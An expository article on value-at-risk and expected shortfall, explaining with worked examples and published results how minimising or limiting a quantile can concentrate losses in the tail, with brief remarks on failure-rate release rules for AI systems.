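# Quantile and tail-risk objectives, and whether optimisation moves risk beyond the measured level

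## Quantiles, value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A quantile objective evaluates an uncertain prospect, such as an investment portfolio or the output of a machine, by a single point of the distribution of its losses. For example, a bank might hold enough capital to cover its losses on 99 trading days out of 100, or an engineer might require a reservoir to meet demand in 99 years out of 100. Such objectives are easy to state, but the bank still doesn't know by how much its losses will exceed that capital on the remaining day.

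Since the late 1990s, researchers in finance and operations research have studied what happens when people try to reduce such a number rather than just report it. The losses may shrink, or they may move into the cases that the number leaves out, where they are rarer and larger. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because developers use measured failure rates to train AI systems, choose between them and approve them for use.

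### Two numbers from one loss distribution

Write Y for the loss, a number that says how bad an outcome is. Larger is worse, and a gain counts as a negative loss. Nobody knows Y in advance. What one can hope to know is its distribution, meaning the probability P(Y ≤ x) that the loss stays at or below x, for every x. Value-at-risk, or VaR, picks one number out of that distribution once somebody has fixed a confidence level p, say 0.95. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, define it as

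VaR_p(Y) = inf{x : P(Y ≤ x) ≥ p}.

VaR is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least p. Statisticians call it the p-quantile. The formula uses "inf" (infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers) because single loss values often have positive probability, so there may be no x for which the probability of a loss at or below x is exactly p. Losses greater than VaR make up the tail.

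Expected shortfall, or ES, is an average over the tail:

ES_p(Y) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaR_u(Y) du, with u running from p to 1.

The integral adds up the VaR at every confidence level above p, and the division turns the total into a mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call this the literal transcription of the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", where α is the uncovered share, 1 − p in the notation here. They also show that ES is the same quantity as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a name common in operations research. Many papers, including theirs, count profits as positive and losses as negative, so their signs may differ from those used here.

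A 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, made VaR at the 99% level the main tool for setting capital against market losses (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2005, *Subadditivity Re–Examined*). The rules now use ES for most of that purpose.

To see how VaR and ES differ, take 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 95 lose 1, four lose 10 and one loses 1,000. The probability of losing 1 or less is exactly 0.95, so VaR at 0.95 is 1. The worst 5% of outcomes are the four losses of 10 and the one of 1,000, which total 1,040, so ES is 1,040 / 5 = 208. If the worst outcome loses 10,000 instead, VaR at 0.95 is still 1, but ES rises to 2,008.

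| Confidence level p | VaR, worst loss 1,000 | ES, worst loss 1,000 | VaR, worst loss 10,000 | ES, worst loss 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 104.5 | 1 | 1,004.5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 208 | 1 | 2,008 |
| 0.97 | 10 | 340 | 10 | 3,340 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.995 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

VaR increases a hundredfold between the 0.99 and 0.995 levels when the worst loss is 1,000, and a thousandfold when it is 10,000. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn of this sensitivity and suggest computing VaR at several levels. VaR at every level would determine the whole distribution, so reporting one level or a few loses information.

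In the row for 0.97, ES is 340, the average of the worst 3% of outcomes, which are the thousand and two of the four tens. Sarykalin and colleagues call this splitting an atom, where an atom is a single value with positive probability. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the current international standard for the capital that banks hold against market losses, describes ES as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. That description works when losses vary smoothly but fails when they are lumpy. Here it would give 1,000, because VaR is 10 and the only loss above 10 is the thousand. The difference matters for AI because test results are nearly always lumpy, with a system either passing or failing.

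### A limit on VaR is a chance constraint

Engineers seldom speak of VaR. They write chance constraints, which require that a loss exceed some fixed threshold c with at most a fixed probability. The two are one requirement in different notation:

P(Y > c) ≤ 1 − p is equivalent to VaR_p(Y) ≤ c.

This follows from the definition of VaR as the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least p. If c also meets that condition, VaR cannot be larger than c. Conversely, if VaR is at most c, the loss is at least as likely to stay at or below c as to stay at or below VaR, so it stays at or below c with probability at least p.

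A familiar kind of release rule for AI systems is a limit on VaR. Suppose a developer will release a system only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. If each failure has a loss Y of 1 and each success a loss of 0, the rule limits P(Y > 0) to 0.001, which holds VaR at the 0.999 level to zero. (Strictly, the constraint allows a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which "fewer than" excludes.) Everything true of VaR limits in finance is therefore true of this rule. In addition, the developer observes the failure rate on an evaluation set, the cases on which the system runs before use, and the rate in deployment may differ.

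The rule does not depend on how severe a failure is. If two systems each fail once in 2,000 cases, one by misformatting a date and the other by deleting a customer's records, both pass with the same score. Switching from VaR to ES would not separate them if the loss is 0 or 1. Half of the worst 1 in 1,000 cases are failures for both systems, so ES at 0.999 is 0.5 for both. ES separates them only if the developer's loss reflects severity. For example, if a misformatted date scores 1 and a deleted record scores 1,000, ES is 0.5 for the first system and 500 for the second.

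Sarykalin and colleagues also point out that a designer with several requirements must decide whether to set a separate probability for each or one joint probability for all of them, and that there is little guidance on how high to set any of these levels. The choice matters because if ten kinds of failure are each limited to 1 in 1,000, a failure can still occur in up to 1 case in 100.

### Coherence and subadditivity

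The best-known criticism of VaR concerns how it treats combined risks. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure ought to have and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. Three are hard to dispute. A position that loses at least as much as another in every outcome must not receive a lower risk, doubling a position must double its risk, and adding a guaranteed loss of 5 must raise the risk by 5. The fourth, subadditivity, requires that the risk of two positions held together be no greater than the sum of their separate risks, or ρ(Y + Z) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(Z) for a risk measure ρ. The reasoning is that diversification should not appear to increase risk, and that a firm should be able to bound its total risk by adding up its departments' risks.

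VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity. Suppose two independent loans each have a 0.04 probability of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. Each loan alone has a VaR of zero at the 0.95 level, because its 4% chance of default is less than 5%. For the two together, the probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so VaR is 100. A lender who must keep VaR at zero may therefore lend 200 to a single borrower but not 100 to each of two borrowers. The expected loss is the same, yet the single loan is 25 times as likely to lose the full 200. ES at the same level is 160 for the single loan and about 103 for the pair, so it ranks the pair as less risky. This agrees with Acerbi and Tasche's proof that ES is coherent for any loss distribution, including discontinuous ones, provided the average loss is finite.

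Researchers dispute how much this should count against VaR in practice. Daníelsson and colleagues proved that if the returns on two assets have power-law tails thin enough for the mean to exist, VaR is subadditive far enough out in the tail. Most financial assets comfortably meet that condition. In simulations from a model fitted to daily returns on Microsoft and Goldman Sachs shares, they found that VaR almost never violated subadditivity. They concluded that coherence alone is no reason to abandon VaR for a more complicated measure.

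However, they make exceptions for currencies with a fixed exchange rate that governments occasionally devalue, risky short-term bonds that either pay or default, and some options. The value of these assets barely moves most of the time and then jumps. The two loans above behave like that, and so does a system that handles a rare kind of input very badly. The defence also covers only subadditivity. VaR at 0.95 leaves out the size of the worst losses even for distributions where it is subadditive.

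### Ignoring the tail, worsening it and detecting it

VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its quantile. It does not follow that minimising VaR makes those losses worse, or that nobody would notice until too late. Each of these claims needs its own argument and a different kind of evidence.

By definition, VaR ignores the tail at any confidence level below 1, since the largest loss can grow without limit and leave VaR unchanged. Sarykalin and colleagues observe that this can be useful, because the far tail is often the least known part of a distribution, and a measure that leaves it out gives steadier estimates and is not thrown off by a bad model of extreme events. They also describe the danger that VaR may not reflect the risk of selling options that pay out only after a very large market move. A trader who sells these options without holding anything to cover the payout collects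 a premium nearly every time but occasionally loses enormously.

A risk measure makes the tail worse only when someone uses it to choose among alternatives, and at least one of them improves the measured level at the tail's expense. In the example with 100 outcomes, two plans might each cut the 95 small losses from 1 to 0. The first plan changes nothing else, while the second turns each of the five bad outcomes into a loss of 2,000. VaR at 0.95 drops from 1 to 0 under both plans, so a person who looks only at VaR has no reason to prefer either. ES covers only the worst five outcomes, so it stays at 208 under the first plan and rises to 2,000 under the second. Only the second plan is risk shifting, a change that improves the measured level and raises the probability or severity of losses in the tail. Which plan a VaR-minimiser ends up with depends on which plans are available and what they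 cost.

For some loss distributions, minimising VaR does no harm even though VaR ignores the size of losses in the tail. If losses are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, VaR at 0.95 is μ + 1.64σ and ES is μ + 2.06σ. Both depend only on μ and σ, so the tail cannot change without the middle changing too. Sarykalin and colleagues report that minimising VaR and minimising ES lead to the same portfolio for normal losses and for the wider family of elliptical distributions.

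In other settings the person choosing can shape losses outcome by outcome, and then the measure matters a great deal. Embrechts and colleagues criticise earlier comparisons of VaR and ES for applying both to the same portfolio. A regulator's choice of measure creates incentives before anyone has measured anything, so a bank under a VaR rule and a bank under an ES rule will hold different things. In the investment problems they solved, the best position by the VaR criterion typically carries a large loss with a small probability. They add a point that complicates the usual contrast: positions that minimise ES can look much the same. ES includes the size of the large loss in the reported risk, whereas VaR omits it. Counting the tail, in other words, does not guarantee a position without one. (ES also has a formula that makes it much easier to minimise than VaR, which accounts for a good part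 of its popularity.)

Whether tests would reveal a bad tail depends on the data and hardly at all on the measure. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of its rules on capital calculated from banks' own models, requires ES at the 97.5% level for ordinary market risk but keeps VaR, at 99.9% over a one-year horizon, for the risk that borrowers default. A loss beyond that VaR level should occur about once in a thousand years. According to the chapter, direct validation by standard backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with actual profits and losses, "will not be possible", and banks must rely on stress tests and scenario analyses that go beyond the historical record.

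Replacing VaR with ES would not remove the difficulty. In the example, the true ES at 0.95 is 208, but a random sample of 50 outcomes has about a 60% chance of missing the loss of 1,000. If it does, the ES computed from that sample will be at most 10. The number of draws needed can be calculated, and it is large for rare failures.

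## Why minimising a quantile can concentrate loss in the tail

Minimising VaR makes the tail worse when losses removed from ordinary outcomes have to move to other outcomes. Sellers of options or insurance face this constraint. They raise money today by promising payments later, and buyers will pay only if the promises are worth the price. The seller can choose the outcomes in which the payments fall due but can't eliminate them.

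### Placing a fixed amount of loss

Suppose the average loss must be x0, every outcome must lose between 0 and m, and the seller wants the lowest possible VaR at level p. Let v be the VaR of any plan that meets these terms. Outcomes that lose v or less have a total probability of at least p, by the definition of VaR. The remaining outcomes have a probability of at most 1 − p, and none of them can lose more than m. The average loss therefore satisfies

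x0 ≤ p × v + (1 − p) × m,

which gives a lower limit for VaR:

v ≥ (x0 − (1 − p) × m) / p.

VaR also can't go below 0, because no outcome has a loss below 0. To reach the limit, the seller picks outcomes with a total probability of 1 − p, assigns them the maximum loss m, and spreads the remaining loss evenly over the other outcomes.

With an average loss x0 = 1 and p = 0.95, a seller who spreads the loss evenly loses 1 in every outcome, so VaR and ES are both 1. If the maximum loss m is 20, the seller can instead lose 20 in 5% of outcomes and nothing in the rest. The average is still 0.05 × 20 = 1, but VaR falls to 0 and ES rises to 20. If m is 10, losing 10 in 5% of outcomes accounts for only half of the average. The seller has to spread the other 0.5 over the remaining 95% of outcomes, which gives a VaR of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and an ES of 10.

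| Largest loss allowed, m | Lowest VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The average loss stays the same, so someone who watched both it and VaR would see only an improvement. Lowering VaR by 1 while keeping the average fixed means raising the loss in the tail by p / (1 − p), which is 19 when p = 0.95.

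At a stricter confidence level of 0.99, reducing the loss by 1 in the other 99% of outcomes adds 99 to the loss in the worst 1%. VaR therefore reaches 0 only if the seller can lose 100 in the worst 1% of outcomes. If the largest possible loss is 20, the best VaR is about 0.81. A stricter level helps when losses are capped, but without a cap the seller moves the same average loss into rarer and larger losses.

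Once m exceeds 20, VaR at 0.95 is 0 and no longer helps the seller choose between options. With a cap of 100, the seller could lose 20 in 5% of outcomes or 100 in 1% of them, and VaR would be 0 either way. If x0 is a minimum rather than an exact amount, the seller could even lose 100 in 5% of outcomes, for an average loss of 5, and VaR would still be 0.

The argument depends on the fixed average, so it doesn't apply to someone who can simply prevent ordinary losses.

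### When outcomes carry different prices

So far, we have assumed that a loss of 1 raises the same amount of money in every outcome. In real markets, people pay more for a payment that arrives in a crash than for an equally likely payment in a boom. Embrechts and colleagues represent this with a pricing density γ, which assigns a positive number to each outcome and averages 1. A position that loses g raises E[γg] today, where E is the average over all outcomes. The seller must raise at least x0, so E[γg] ≥ x0. They solve this problem under three limits on g.

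When losses must lie between 0 and m, a case that He and Zhou had studied in 2011, the seller puts m on the share 1 − p of outcomes with the highest γ and one smaller loss on all the others. VaR can reach 0 exactly when

m × ES_p(γ) ≥ x0 / (1 − p),

where ES_p(γ) is the average of γ over those most expensive outcomes. If γ is 1 everywhere, the numbers above give m ≥ 20 again. If γ is 3 in the most expensive 5%, each unit of loss there raises three times as much money, and a cap of 6.67 is enough. Unequal prices therefore make it easier to reach a low VaR by concentrating losses.

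They also determine where the large loss falls. In classic equilibrium models, γ is highest where the underlying asset loses most, so a seller who minimises VaR would take the large loss when holders of that asset also lose most.

The second limit is 0 ≤ g ≤ X, where X is a loss that a firm already faces. The firm pays to remove part of X and keeps g, but it cannot afford to remove all of X. Wang (2021) points out in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* that buying insurance is a special case. Let q be the lowest VaR the firm can reach, and suppose q > 0. The firm keeps X in full on outcomes with a total probability of 1 − p and caps its loss at q in all the others. Reducing a loss from X to q costs (X − q)γ, so the firm keeps X in full on the outcomes where this cost is highest. If every unit of cover costs the same, those are the outcomes with the largest losses.

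In this version the tail is neither better nor worse than it would have been with no insurance. The firm has missed the chance to spend the same premium on covering its largest losses.

Without limits on g, the problem has no solution because the seller can make VaR as low as they like. To get a VaR of d, Embrechts and colleagues assign a loss of d to outcomes with total probability p and put the rest of the loss on the remaining 1 − p. With γ = 1 and the same numbers as before, a seller who wants a VaR of −100 (a gain of 100) loses 1,920 in the other 5% of outcomes. For a VaR of −1,000, the tail loss is 19,020. The average loss is still 1 in both cases. VaR goes to minus infinity as the tail loss grows, and the objective does not penalise that loss.

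### The jump at the measured level

In both problems with limits, the solution jumps at p. In the example with m = 10, VaR is 0.53 at every level up to 0.95 and 10 at every level above it. The jump is exactly at p because the seller does best by using the whole allowance, putting the loss of 10 on exactly 5% of outcomes. With only 4%, the other outcomes would have to account for more of the average loss, and VaR would rise to about 0.63. With 6%, the loss of 10 would extend below the 0.95 level, and VaR would be 10.

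This leaves the seller exposed to small errors in the model. If the probability of the bad outcomes is really 5.01%, VaR is 10 and not 0.53. (An error of the same size in the other direction leaves VaR unchanged, and ES stays close to 10 either way.)

Embrechts and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let X be the investor's model and Z the true one. The investor chooses the best position under X and reports its VaR under X, but the position's true risk depends on Z. They call a risk measure robust against optimisation if some optimal position exists whose true risk approaches the reported risk as Z approaches X. VaR fails this test in all three problems. In the problem without limits, no optimal position exists, and in the other two VaR fails under mild conditions.

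The proof for losses capped at m uses the jump directly. It shifts the outcomes just outside the bad set by a tiny amount ε, so that some of them cross into it. The probability of the bad set then exceeds 1 − p and VaR jumps to m, however small ε is. No outcome moves by more than ε, so X and Z are close by any of the usual measures of distance between random losses. A nearly correct model is therefore not enough to prevent the jump.

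Their example uses a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy-tailed losses. The probability of a loss above x is x^−θ for x > 1, and the investor estimates θ to be 5. Prices follow γ(x) = x, x0 is 1, and the investor can keep any part of the loss but can't add to it. To minimise VaR at the 0.99 level, the investor keeps losses above 2.51 in full and cuts all smaller losses to about 0.73, which is the reported VaR. Suppose the true θ is 4.99. A loss above 2.51 then has a probability of 1.009%, just over the allowed 1%, so the actual VaR is 2.52, the same as if the investor had bought no protection.

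Embrechts and colleagues also simulated investors who estimate θ from samples. The mean squared difference between reported and actual risk was large for VaR and tiny for ES.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo argued in 2010 that VaR is more robust than coherent risk measures such as ES, but they compared the measures on a given position, whereas this result concerns optimised positions. VaR responds smoothly to small changes in a distribution as long as the distribution has no jump at p. Most distributions that nobody has optimised meet this condition, but minimising VaR creates a jump at p. Embrechts and colleagues present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that all risk measures have this problem when regulators adopt them, but that it is much worse for VaR than for others.

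The theorem doesn't cover problems with limits where the investor can reduce VaR to the lowest possible loss. With a cap of 100 in the earlier example, the seller can put the whole required loss on 1% of outcomes, leaving four percentage points to spare, so a small error in the tail probability does no harm. But minimising VaR gives the seller no reason to prefer this plan to losing 20 in exactly 5% of outcomes. Wang calls optimising VaR "too greedy" because it relies on the model having the right tail probability.

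One remedy is to minimise the worst VaR over all models within some distance ε of X. Embrechts and colleagues solved one case of this, with losses capped at m. In their solution, the investor leaves a safety margin, so small errors no longer make VaR jump. But the optimal position still has only two values, one of which is a large loss with a small probability, so the remedy does little to protect whoever bears that loss.

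### Choosing which outcomes to give up

Mathematicians working on hedging had already met the same structure. A hedger who owes a payment H at a future date can trade beforehand to have the money ready. In a complete market, trading can reproduce any payment, so a perfect hedge exists and has a definite cost. In *Quantile Hedging*, Föllmer and Leukert consider a hedger who has less money than that and maximises the probability of covering H in full.

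They solve the problem in two steps. The hedger first selects the most probable set of outcomes that the budget can cover, then buys a hedge that pays H on that set and nothing elsewhere. The lecture notes *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2013) call the result a digital-type option, since it pays everything or nothing.

The first step uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which concerns statistical tests that decide between a null hypothesis and an alternative. Among tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that detects the alternative most often will reject the null where the data are most likely under the alternative relative to the null. In hedging, the probability of success replaces the detection rate, and the share of the full hedging cost that the hedger can afford replaces the false-alarm rate. The hedger should therefore cover the outcomes that offer the most probability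 per unit of cost.

With finitely many outcomes, this becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most value into a limited weight, as *Optimal partial hedging in a discrete-time market as a knapsack problem* (2009) shows.

A hedger can also fix the probability of failure and minimise the cost. The hedger then leaves unhedged the outcomes where γ × H is largest, until their total probability reaches the permitted level. A firm that faces a loss X and can reduce its VaR to 0 may follow the same rule, with X in place of H.

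The earlier example of 100 outcomes, where 95 lose 1, four lose 10 and one loses 1,000, shows how strong the incentive is to leave the largest loss uncovered. If cover costs its average payout, covering every loss costs 11.35. Leaving out the loss of 1,000 reduces the cost to 1.35, a saving of 88%, and the cover still pays the full loss in 99 of the 100 outcomes.

Föllmer and Leukert analyse a call option, which pays the amount by which a stock price exceeds a fixed strike price, using Black–Scholes, the standard model of stock prices in option pricing. If the stock's expected growth rate is at most the square of its volatility, the hedger does not cover the outcomes in which the stock ends highest and the option pays most. In their example the stock starts at 1, the strike price is 0.5, the growth rate is 0.5, the volatility is 1 and the horizon is 10.

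| Accepted probability of failure | Capital needed, as a share of a perfect hedge |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.33 |

A hedger who accepts a 1% chance of failure therefore saves about 0.23, a quarter of the roughly 0.92 that a perfect hedge costs with these settings. By the same formulas, the hedge fails when the stock ends above about 1,570. The hedger then owes the whole payment, about 11,800 on average, with nothing set aside. The settings are extreme, with a very volatile stock over a long period, but they show that the probability of a shortfall is a poor guide to its size.

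The hedger gives up the outcomes that cost the most to cover relative to the probability they add. These tend to be the outcomes with large losses, because the cost of cover grows with the payment, while a covered outcome counts as one success whatever the payment. But if the growth rate exceeds the square of the volatility, very high stock prices are likely enough, compared with what the market charges for payments in those outcomes, to be worth covering. The hedger then covers very low and very high stock prices and gives up a band in the middle.

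Föllmer and Leukert acknowledge that their method can be criticised for leaving out the size of the shortfall. They suggest replacing the probability of a shortfall with the average of some increasing function of its size. In the simplest version, the hedger minimises the average shortfall. The size of H then no longer affects the ranking, because a larger payment raises the cost of cover and the benefit in the same proportion. Barski (2014), in *On the shortfall risk control*, instead adds a limit on the shortfall that must hold with certainty, which rules out the threat of bankruptcy in the classical solutions.

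### Reducing the probability or the severity

People sometimes pay to make a loss less likely or less severe. A company can make a successful cyberattack less likely by buying firewalls and training its staff to recognise phishing. It can also limit the damage from an attack by keeping backups and preparing a recovery plan. Economists call the first kind of spending self-protection and the second self-insurance.

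Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, studies an agent who can pay to reduce both the probability and the severity of a single possible loss. The initial probability and severity are known, and the agent chooses how far to reduce each to minimise the sum of spending and VaR at level p. VaR is 0 if the remaining probability is at most 1 − p and equals the remaining severity otherwise.

If the company brings the probability of an attack down to 1 − p or less, it always does best to stop exactly at 1 − p (or do nothing if the probability starts below that) and spend nothing on reducing severity. Reducing either one further costs money and leaves VaR at 0. Under this plan, the company buys firewalls until attacks are just rare enough and keeps no backups, so severity stays at its initial value.

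Severity doesn't rise above its initial level because Chong's model treats that level as the maximum. The model therefore shows the agent neglecting the tail rather than shifting risk. If the agent could save money by letting severity rise further, by the same reasoning it would let severity rise to the new limit.

The agent's other option is to leave the probability alone, accept a positive VaR and spend on reducing severity. Chong proves that a VaR-minimiser never needs to combine the two, even if buying both together is cheaper, whereas an agent who minimises ES sometimes does. In a numerical example, the loss has an initial probability of 0.3 and a severity of 1, which the agent can reduce to as low as 0.05 and 0.2. The average loss in the last column is the probability times the severity.

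| Confidence level p | Probability chosen | Severity chosen | Spending | VaR | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

Raising the confidence level from 0.70 to 0.90 makes the agent reduce the probability of the loss from 0.3 to 0.1. At 0.95 the probability returns to 0.3, because getting VaR to 0 would cost about 1.14, which is more than the agent would lose by accepting the risk. The stricter standard leads to less protection because the agent is free to trade VaR against spending. A regulator who required a VaR of 0 at the 0.95 level would force the probability down to 0.05, but the severity would still be 1.

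## When a quantile limit raises extreme losses and when it does not

Most people who are subject to a VaR rule treat it as a limit to stay within, not as something to minimise. A fund manager, for example, wants a high return. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out that, under a single limit at the end of the investment period, such a manager's worst losses become larger than they would be with no limit. Later researchers found the opposite for a limit that the manager has to recalculate continually.

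### One limit at the end of the period

The investor starts with wealth of 1, trades stocks and a riskless bond until a fixed date, and maximises the expected utility of final wealth W. Utility rises with wealth but by less and less, so the investor dislikes risk. The limit requires final wealth to reach a floor F with probability at least p:

P(W ≥ F) ≥ p.

Basak and Shapiro write α for the uncovered share, 1 − p. If the loss is Y = 1 − W, their requirement is the same as VaR_p(Y) ≤ 1 − F. Setting p = 0 removes the limit, and setting p = 1 turns it into portfolio insurance, which keeps wealth at or above the floor in every outcome.

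The market is complete, so the investor can choose final wealth separately for each outcome, provided the whole plan costs no more than 1 today. The cost depends on ξ, the pricing density γ of the previous section discounted for interest. The value of ξ is highest in the outcomes where the stock market has done worst.

The solution has three regions. Where ξ is low, the investor ends above the floor and behaves like someone with no limit and slightly less money. Where ξ is higher, final wealth equals F. In the outcomes with the highest ξ, which have a total probability of 1 − p, the investor buys no protection and ends far below the floor.

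Basak and Shapiro's main example has p = 0.99, F = 0.9, a horizon of one year, an interest rate of 5% and logarithmic utility. The market's return exceeds the interest rate by 0.4 times its volatility. An investor with no limit then ends with wealth of 1/ξ. Solving their equations gives the final wealth at four points in the range of market outcomes.

| Market outcome | No limit | Limit at 0.99 | Floor in every outcome |
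|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 90% of outcomes | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| Median | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Worse than 90% of outcomes | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worse than 99.5% of outcomes | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Without the limit, the investor has about a 28% chance of ending below 0.9. The limit reduces this to 1%, and the investor ends with exactly 0.9 in 37% of outcomes. Final wealth never lies between 0.40 and 0.90, so the loss jumps at p, as it does for someone who minimises VaR.

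Like Föllmer and Leukert's hedger, the investor gives up the outcomes that cost the most to protect. Raising wealth from W to F costs ξ × (F − W) per unit of probability, and the shortfall F − W itself grows with ξ because an investor with no limit ends poorest where ξ is highest. Mathematically, the limit acts like a fixed bonus for each outcome with W ≥ F. The investor protects an outcome when this bonus exceeds the cost of reaching F minus the utility gained from the extra wealth. This net cost rises with ξ, so a single cutoff in ξ separates the protected outcomes from the unprotected ones.

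The cutoff depends only on p and the distribution of ξ, so the investor's wealth, preferences and floor do not affect it as long as the limit binds. If a regulator sets the same p for many firms in the same market, this model implies that they all leave the same outcomes unprotected and suffer their large losses together.

Those losses exceed those of an investor with no limit because the investor with the limit pays for the floor in the middle region by accepting less wealth in all other outcomes, good and bad. In the example, final wealth outside the middle region is 1/(1.12ξ), about 11% less than 1/ξ. The average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes rises from 0.605 to 0.647. For a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, Basak and Shapiro prove that the average shortfall in the unprotected outcomes is at least as large with the limit as without it.

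The increase is modest. Over the horizons, confidence levels and degrees of risk aversion in their main table, losses in the worst outcomes are 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. Less extreme outcomes improve a great deal. In the example, the average loss over the worst 5% falls from 0.50 to 0.21. This is still risk shifting, and it matters most to a supervisor who worries about the few outcomes that bankrupt a firm. (Basak and Shapiro propose a limit on expected losses instead, which reduces losses in those outcomes too.)

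The plan sometimes requires the investor to gamble. Suppose a tenth of the year is left and the market is near the boundary between protected and unprotected outcomes. By Basak and Shapiro's formulas, the investor then has wealth of about 0.64 and holds 2.7 times the share in stocks that an investor with no limit would. Wealth will rise to the floor if stocks do well and fall to about 0.4 if they do badly. In their model of the whole market, investors who trade this way make stock prices more volatile when the market is down and less volatile when it is up.

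### A limit recalculated from the current position

The gamble is possible because nobody applies the limit again after the first day. At the point just described, the investor has about a 42% chance of ending below the floor. This doesn't breach the limit, because the permitted 1% is the probability calculated at the start. Banks recalculate VaR daily or weekly.

Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, model that practice. Their trader must keep VaR within a limit at every moment, calculating it over a short window ahead and treating the portfolio as fixed during the window. In practice the window is two weeks, according to *CRRA Utility Maximization Under Dynamic Risk Constraint*. Cuoco, He and Isaenko find that the limit always reduces the trader's exposure to risk, and that it also reduces the probability of extreme losses.

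The limit works here as a cap on the share of wealth in stocks, which Barucci and Cosso (2011), in *Portfolio choices and VaR constraint with a defaultable asset*, write out. Let π be that share, r the interest rate, m the stock's average return above r, σ its volatility and τ the length of the window. Suppose VaR at the 0.99 level may not exceed a fraction ζ of current wealth. If volatility is constant, π has to satisfy

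(r + πm − π²σ²/2)τ − 2.33πσ√τ ≥ ln(1 − ζ).

The left side is the logarithm of the wealth growth that the trader falls short of only 1% of the time. Barucci and Cosso use r = 2%, m = 3%, σ = 15%, a window of ten trading days and ζ = 5%. With those values, π can't exceed 0.76. A trader with logarithmic utility and no limit would choose m/σ² = 1.33, borrowing to buy stock worth more than their wealth.

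The trader's choice of π determines the whole distribution of losses over the window. To reduce VaR, the trader must hold less stock, which also makes extreme losses less likely. If the limit already binds, the trader can't take the 2.7-fold position of Basak and Shapiro's investor. The permitted loss also shrinks with wealth, so a trader who has lost half their wealth can then risk only 5% of what remains. Cuoco et al. show that in this setting any limit on the average loss in the tail is equivalent to some limit on VaR, and vice versa.

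The two results concern different limits, so they don't contradict each other. In the 2001 working paper with the same title, Cuoco and his co-authors called the earlier conclusions "incorrect" for a VaR that traders re-evaluate. In the published version, they say only that the concerns don't apply in that case.

Recalculating VaR would do less to restrain a trader who could sell options on rare events. If an option has only a 0.5% chance of paying out in any two-week window, selling it does not raise VaR at the 0.99 level, however often the bank recalculates.

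### Checks at regular intervals

Supervisors may check long-term investors much less often. A rule that took effect in 2007 required Dutch pension funds to keep the probability of being underfunded one year ahead below 2.5%, which is a VaR limit at p = 0.975. Pension obligations often run for 15 years or more. Shi and Werker (2011), in *Economic Costs and Benefits of Imposing Short-Horizon Value-at-Risk Type Regulation*, study an investor who faces a series of such limits and trades freely between checks.

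With one check halfway and another at the end, they solve the problem backwards. The second half is Basak and Shapiro's problem again, so the investor leaves the worst 1 − p of outcomes unprotected. In the first half, the investor must also reach the halfway point with enough wealth to meet the next limit. The minimum is the price of the cheapest plan that meets that limit, which ends with F in a share p of outcomes and nothing in the most expensive ones.

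In the one-year example above, a check after six months would make this minimum about 0.86. Wealth at that point could not be lower even after a severe crash, whereas with only the final check it could be below 0.5. Repeated checks therefore prevent large losses before the final date.

Repeated limits don't prevent large losses in the final period. An investor who reaches the halfway point with wealth barely above 0.86 can meet the second limit only by giving up almost everything in the worst 1% of outcomes. Basak and Shapiro also note that their solution keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly. Repeating a limit is therefore weaker than applying it continually to the current position.

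Shi and Werker find that more frequent checks make both very low and very high wealth less likely. Losing the chance of very high wealth can be expensive. In *Short-horizon regulation for long-term investors* (2012), they consider a pension plan whose assets cover 96% of its obligations. They estimate that an annual VaR limit costs the plan the equivalent of about 2.5–3.8% of initial wealth over 15 years. They estimate the same cost for an annual ES limit, which leads to a similar portfolio.

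### Price jumps and changing volatility

The models so far assume that prices move without jumps. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) returns to a single limit at the final date but lets the stock price drop suddenly. The investor can hedge these drops with options. In one case, drops happen once a year on average, but the market prices protection as if they happened 1.5 times a year.

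The cutoff for ξ then rises from 2.23 to 3.51. An investor who ignores the drops and keeps the old cutoff leaves too many outcomes unprotected and, by the paper's formulas, has about a 4.5% chance of ending below the floor, although the limit allows only 1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may explain why many institutions broke their VaR limits in the 2008 financial crisis.

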